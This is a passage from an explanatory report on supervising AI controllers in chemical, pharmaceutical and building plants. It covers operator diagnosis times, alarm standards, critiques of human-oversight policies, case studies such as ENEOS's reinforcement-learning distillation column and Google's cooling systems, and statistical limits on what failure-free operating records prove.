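| Result | Temperature peaks at about 144 °C | Reactor passes 150 °C one minute into the diagnosis |

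If the temperature rises at r °C a minute, the operator succeeds only when 12.5 × r is less than 12, the number of degrees between the alarm and the limit. The fastest rise the operator can handle is therefore just under 1 °C a minute. Setting the alarm at 134 °C would raise this to about 1.3 °C a minute, but would probably cause more false alarms because 134 °C is closer to the normal temperature. At 4 °C a minute, no useful alarm setting would give the operator enough time. CISA and its partners warn of this danger.

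Diagnosis is the least certain part of the estimate. If the operator needed 15 minutes, the low end of Bainbridge's range, to understand the process, the slower fault would peak just below 148 °C and still be manageable. If diagnosis took 30 minutes, the reactor would pass its limit. Bainbridge concludes that manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

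The operator also has to deal with other alarms. Under ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, an acceptable average for one operator is about one alarm every ten minutes, and the most an operator can manage is about two in that time. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The reactor fault alone would take 11 minutes of the operator's attention, so the operator can keep up with even the acceptable rate only if most alarms are much quicker to resolve. In a flood, the operator has less than a minute for each alarm, and an eight-minute diagnosis is realistic only if the important alarm stands out.

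A low alarm rate isn't enough if most alarms are false. The detector described earlier sounds only about once every 100 minutes, well within the standard's benchmark, but it produces about 100 false alarms for each real fault.

Some faults, such as a biased glucose reading, set off no alarm. With one laboratory sample a day, such a fault can go undetected for a whole day, however quickly the technician responds afterwards.

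### When oversight makes a weak system acceptable

Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that unreliable oversight can be worse than useless. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who makes the final decision.

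The policies concern government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, but the same thing could happen in a plant. A supplier might leave a known weakness in a controller because the manual requires an operator to monitor the controller. After an accident, investigators could blame the operator for missing a fault that developed in three minutes.

Human-factors research offers several remedies, some of which Bainbridge proposed long before Green's paper. Displays can show target values beside the measurements to make deviations easier to see. However, a display designed for normal operation can hide abnormal conditions, and operators who depend on it may struggle if it fails. Simulators can train operators to respond quickly to known faults, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators also need practice in general problem-solving.

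Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift. This could harm a cell culture, since manual feeding in the Banner study allowed much larger swings in glucose than automatic feeding. A plant might limit such practice to development batches or a simulator. A forum post, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, proposes the tougher exercise of asking whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in the week the question is asked. For a plant, this would test staffing and procedures as well as individual skill.

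These remedies don't fully answer Green's objection, because a plant can adopt all of them and still have a supervisor who reacts too late. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The FDA's advice to test the person and the model together has a similar aim. Such tests should be easier in plants than in courts, because a plant can measure whether a reactor stayed below 150 °C, while people may disagree about whether a judge was right to overrule an algorithm.

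### How much credit a supervisor deserves

A plant can't assume that its operators will fail at the rate measured in air traffic control or radiology. Many processes change more slowly than air traffic, and operators have alarms, colleagues and a stake in the result, all of which should help. But faults are much rarer in plants than in any of these experiments, shifts are longer, and skills have years to fade. Plant operators probably also struggle to take over from automation they rely on, but how much they struggle has to be measured in each plant.

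A plant can test this with unannounced drills on a simulator. By the rule used earlier for test batches, 29 drills without a failure would show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than about 10% of such faults. The plant could then assume that supervision prevents nine in ten of the accidents these faults would otherwise cause. Showing a failure rate of 1% would take about 300 drills, which few plants could manage. Operators who know they are in a simulator are also likely to be more alert than during a real night shift, so they may miss more than 10% of real faults.

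The drills should involve different operators and include cases where the controller's output looks plausible but is wrong. The plant should repeat them after a major change to the model, because the new version may fail in ways the operators haven't seen. It should also test the controller alone, since a supervisor who often overrides correct actions could make the combined system perform worse than the controller would by itself.

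The reactor and the feed controller show how much the answer depends on the process.

| Arrangement | Time available | Credit for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor that warms by 0.5 °C a minute, with an alarm on its own sensor | 24 minutes after the alarm | Yes, up to the level that drills support |
| Reactor that warms by 4 °C a minute | 3 minutes after the alarm | None; it needs an automatic shutdown |
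| Feed controller limited to 20% changes, with a daily laboratory test | About two days before glucose leaves its range | Yes, if someone reads each result and can correct the feed |
| Feed controller without that limit, with the same test | About three and a half hours | None for rapid overfeeding |
| Technician who approves each dose using only the model's estimate | Until the technician approves the dose | Little, except for doses that are obviously absurd |

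The credit for supervision also depends on who is on duty. If the slower reactor has a trained operator during the day but nobody within reach at night, supervision deserves no credit at night. The owner could switch to a conventional controller for those hours, tighten the AI's limits, or install an automatic shutdown that is reliable enough without the operator.

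## What plants running AI controllers have shown

Simulator drills can test a supervisor, but only a running plant shows how the controller, the supervisor and the safeguards work together. At several plants, learned models have acted without review of each action, in one case for more than four years. Most accounts of these plants come from the companies that sell or use the controllers.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

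ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One distillation column there has to keep its liquid level steady, because fluctuations can harm the product, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Neither PID control nor the plant's more advanced control software could do both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

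The replacement was a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The control-equipment maker Yokogawa developed it in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and Japan's industry ministry subsidised the plant trial, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*. JSR owned the business at the time.

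Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the team introduced the AI controller, based on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa hosted the conference and sponsored the article. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the algorithm there. Engineers then reviewed its actions and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators decided which to type into the control system.

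The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. At their previous pace, operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Rule-based limits restricted what the AI could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff also say that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The operators faced the difficulty Bainbridge described, because they could see that the actions were unusual but couldn't tell whether they were wrong. The AI was apparently right in this case, but on a faster process, an operator who felt the need to phone a manager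 first could stop the AI too late.

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and continued for almost a year, and the two companies announced formal adoption on 30 March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. None of the companies' accounts describes alternating periods of AI and manual control, which would have shown how much of the saving came from the AI.

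The accounts also differ on which model produced the record. The 2023 announcement calls the AI robust because the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The staff's account says that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. If the model did change in April 2022, the 35-day trial is evidence about the earlier version.

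According to Sakura, by 2026 the AI had controlled the column for more than four years without model-related problems. When Yokogawa interviewed the staff, the AI was keeping the level within 5% of its target. The staff wanted to reach 2% and were building another model, and they could return to the existing one if the new one failed.

If the plant used FDA's two ratings, this controller's influence over the valves would be high because it alone controls them. The consequence of an error seems moderate, because interlocks protect the equipment and the plant can reject bad butadiene. The case therefore gives some support for unreviewed control in a middle tier, but little for a controller whose mistakes would go undetected until they hurt someone.

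### Cooling data centres and other buildings

In an older example, Google introduced an AI system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators, who found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose the actions that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

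Google listed eight safeguards. The AI discarded low-confidence actions, and both the cloud software and the local control system checked the rest against operators' limits. The two systems stayed in constant communication, while software watched for breaches of the limits. A breach triggered an automatic transfer to a neutral state, made gradually to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, which reduced the energy savings.

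Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. This comparison can't fully separate the AI's effect from changes in weather, equipment or computing load. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised Google's better-known claim, a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 system, for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

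Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane later ran a much more careful experiment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a learned controller ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, setting temperatures and flows and switching equipment on and off. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

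The AI cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. This is well below Google's 30%, but the buildings were different, and Trane had tuned its own controller before the test, which made it harder to beat. The savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment ran near its maximum and the AI had fewer choices.

The experiment is also rare evidence about an adaptive controller, because the team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far. The AI had control at each site on alternating days, for at most about 45 days in total, and each version was used for at most a day before the next replaced it. The results therefore support the retraining procedure more than any particular version of the model.

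*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the two building tests live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google may have used predictive control. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm is similar to the data-centre one, which weakens that doubt. Whether the system used reinforcement learning or predictive control matters little for oversight, because neural networks determined the actions in either case.

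More recent results are promising but hard to compare. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* cites a controller trained on stored data that achieved savings of 14–21% at a working data centre in 2025. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

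### Gas plants, refineries and cement kilns

Yokogawa has since applied its algorithm to a more dangerous process. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Acid gases can include hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic, so safety there depends heavily on protection that works without the AI. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions. In initial results, use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, fell by 10–15%. The companies were still evaluating the system when they released these figures.

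Aramco's description of the human role is less clear. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) reports that the company lets AI agents act autonomously within guardrails that include keeping a human in the loop. The agents wouldn't be autonomous if a person had to approve every action, so "human in the loop" presumably means a supervisor who can step in.

In oil refining, the American company Imubit sells optimisers that it trains by reinforcement learning. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) reports the company's claim that it has more than 90 closed-loop applications and that its customers include seven of the ten largest US refiners. One customer is the Big West refinery, where a distillation column's results used to vary with the operator on duty. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025)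 describes how the refinery and Imubit trained an optimiser on years of simulated experience. The optimiser adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returned at the top, to raise the yield without flooding the column.

A cement works in Mokra, Czechia, ran a more informative test. Its owner, Heidelberg Materials, added software from Carbon Re to an existing ABB control system. The University of Cambridge, where Carbon Re began, reports on its page *AI for Industrial Decarbonisation* that the plant's fuel cost index fell 4.1% in the first month. The plant's own team then ran the AI for one month and switched it off for another. After allowing for fuel mix and raw materials, they found that the kiln used 2.2% less heat per tonne with the AI on.

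The lower figure is better evidence of what the AI did, because a cost index can fall when a plant burns cheaper fuel, and because the plant rather than the vendor measured the heat. The comparison was also stricter than the one at ENEOS, since the AI had to improve on a working automatic system instead of manual control. Still, two months are too few to rule out other differences between them.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Transforming industrial operations with autonomous AI control*, software from Gigaton, formerly Carbon Re, adjusts fuel mix, kiln speed and oxygen autonomously, and the company now intends it to replace a plant's existing controls instead of running on top of them. The Mokra plant could switch the AI off for a month because it still had the ABB system. A plant that removes its old controls can't use them to compare results with and without the AI, and it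 has no fallback unless it keeps another one in working order.

Climate Solutions News reports ten plants for Gigaton and carbon savings of 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes per plant a year, while ESG Today's *Gigaton Raises $26 Million to Slash Emissions* gives 30,000 tonnes per plant. The numbers may cover different plants or periods. A regulator could hardly base an oversight tier on either figure, and energy savings are weak evidence of safety because a controller can save fuel every day and still respond badly to a rare fault.

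### Process models in approved medicines

An FDA review published in July 2026 found process models in at least 15 approved drug applications, though the review covers much more than AI. Eglovitch reports that 11 of the 15 used models for continuous manufacturing and four for batch production. The products included tablets, antibodies and an inhaled medicine.

Continuous lines probably dominate because a plant needs a way to trace constantly moving material. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *The State of the State Continuous Manufacturing* counts 17 approved submissions that used continuous manufacturing under FDA's Emerging Technology Program. The two counts may not cover the same applications, so their ratio would be misleading.

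FDA approved 12 of the 15 applications an average of about 20 days before their target dates. The other three were late for reasons unrelated to the models. This suggests that a model need not delay approval, but the review covered only applications that had succeeded, so it can't show how many companies abandoned a model because they expected trouble with regulators.

Not all of the 15 approvals are for AI controllers, because some of the models only track material along a production line, using equations that engineers wrote. The published examples that O'Connor and colleagues collected show how much the models can vary in role and type.

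| Process | Type of model | Role | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-drying | Physical equations with a fitted parameter | Helps engineers design a fixed drying cycle | Commercial cycle cut from 80 to 42 hours |
| Tablet line | Residence-time equations | Estimates drug concentration and helps set rejection limits | Prediction error of 1.4% |
| Granulation line | Statistical model fitted to plant data | Detects problems such as blocked filters | Staff corrected faults in real time |
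| Fluid-bed drying | Heat and mass balances with fitted parameters | Controls air temperature and flow | Cycle 20% shorter; tablet weight varied 50% less and hardness 30% less |
| Glucose feeding | Estimates from Raman spectra | Controls glucose by feedback | 25% more product from a cell line in development |
| Glucose feeding | Glucose balance plus a linear model fitted to data | Forecasts the culture and controls growth and production | Higher yield, fewer impurities and a possible 5% cost saving |

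Only the last three models control a process. Of these, the dryer model is the clearest commercial success, but it relies mainly on known physics and uses data to calibrate the equations. An engineer can examine those equations, so the model's record is weak evidence of how a neural network would perform in the same job. The freeze-drying model cut time the most, but it did not control the process, and engineers could test the new cycle before using it.

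The glucose results are closer to learned control, and they agree with the steadier glucose in the Banner study. However, the cell line was still in development, and a higher yield doesn't show that the loop would respond safely to a faulty probe. FDA's approval of a Raman model with feeding control for a biosimilar antibody is stronger evidence that such a loop can satisfy a regulator, but it is a single case, and a plant would still test the product. These records support using feedback control alongside independent tests, but not replacing those tests with a model's predictions.

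### Faults, near misses and incident reports

Luo and colleagues report that in the two buildings, their model's predictions were at first largely unaffected by the actions it was supposed to choose between. The old controller had nearly always made the same choices, so the model could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. Its average error was low, and the team found the fault only by checking how its predictions changed when they altered a setting. A plant that tested such a model only on past data could easily approve it.

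Sensors also drifted, and recalibrating them made the readings jump. Cleaning the heat exchangers changed how efficiently the equipment ran. The team changed the software that carried out the AI's commands several times during the experiment.

The controller had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures. It could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits but could only predict whether measurements would. It sometimes breached the measurement limits, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of action limits left the AI with no permitted action. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly. Plants that rely on limits instead of review should expect to correct the limits as well as the model.

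None of these faults led to a reported injury, and the overheated computer in the Banner study interrupted only the feeding. Both teams were researchers, who have a reason to publish their difficulties. A company that removes a disappointing controller has much less reason to publicize it, and a vendor has even less. Public success stories therefore make AI control seem to work more often than it does, but nobody can estimate the difference without knowing how many plants have tried it.

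Mandatory reports fill only part of this gap, because they can reveal serious harm but will miss many of the errors that safeguards catch. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property. Many process optimisers fall outside the high-risk class, and an error that an interlock stops in time is not a serious incident. In the United States, makers of many approved drugs must tell the FDA within three working days if a batch already on the market fails its specification. That rule doesn't cover a batch that the laboratory rejects before shipment, even if an AI controller spoiled it.

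### What a failure-free year proves

Even a complete and honest record from one plant is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. By the rule used earlier, a controller that runs for T years without failing could still average about 3/T failures a year, which is about three a year if T is one. If failures occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of T years without one is e^(−λT). The last column of the table shows this chance for λ = 1.

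| Record without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures a year | Chance that a controller averaging one failure a year would achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 | 91% |
| 1 year | 3 | 37% |
| 4 years | 0.75 | 2% |
| 60 years | 0.05 | Practically zero |

The 35-day trial at ENEOS was a sensible step before longer use, but a controller that failed every few months would have had a good chance of passing it. Four years of operation is much better evidence, but it is still consistent with a failure every 16 months, even assuming that the model stayed the same, ran almost continuously and had no relevant failures. The term "model-related problems" could easily exclude occasions when an operator or an interlock intervened early.

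The bound is still useful for working out how reliable the other safeguards must be. In the earlier example of a pressure vessel, the relief valve failed once in 100 demands and the owner would tolerate one explosion in 100,000 years. If four years without a dangerous excursion were the only evidence about the controller, the owner should allow for 0.75 excursions a year. The shutdown system could then fail on no more than 0.13% of demands, which is near the strict end of SIL 2. A plant with this operating record could reasonably let the controller act alone only if it had such a shutdown system.

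Pooling data from many plants would help bound the failure rate if vendors published enough about operating hours and failures. If 90 similar controllers each ran for a year without failing, the upper bound on the failure rate would drop to one failure in 30 years. Imubit's 90 applications don't establish this, because they run different processes and the count doesn't show how long each has run or whether any failed. Plants with the same software may also share a hidden fault that appears only under conditions none of them has met.

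Plant owners would learn faster from minor events than from accidents. If a controller triggered its shutdown system ten times in four years, the owner could estimate the rate of these events at 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.6. To make such figures comparable, plants would have to publish the hours each model version spent in control, how often operators took over, and how often a limit or safety function had to act.
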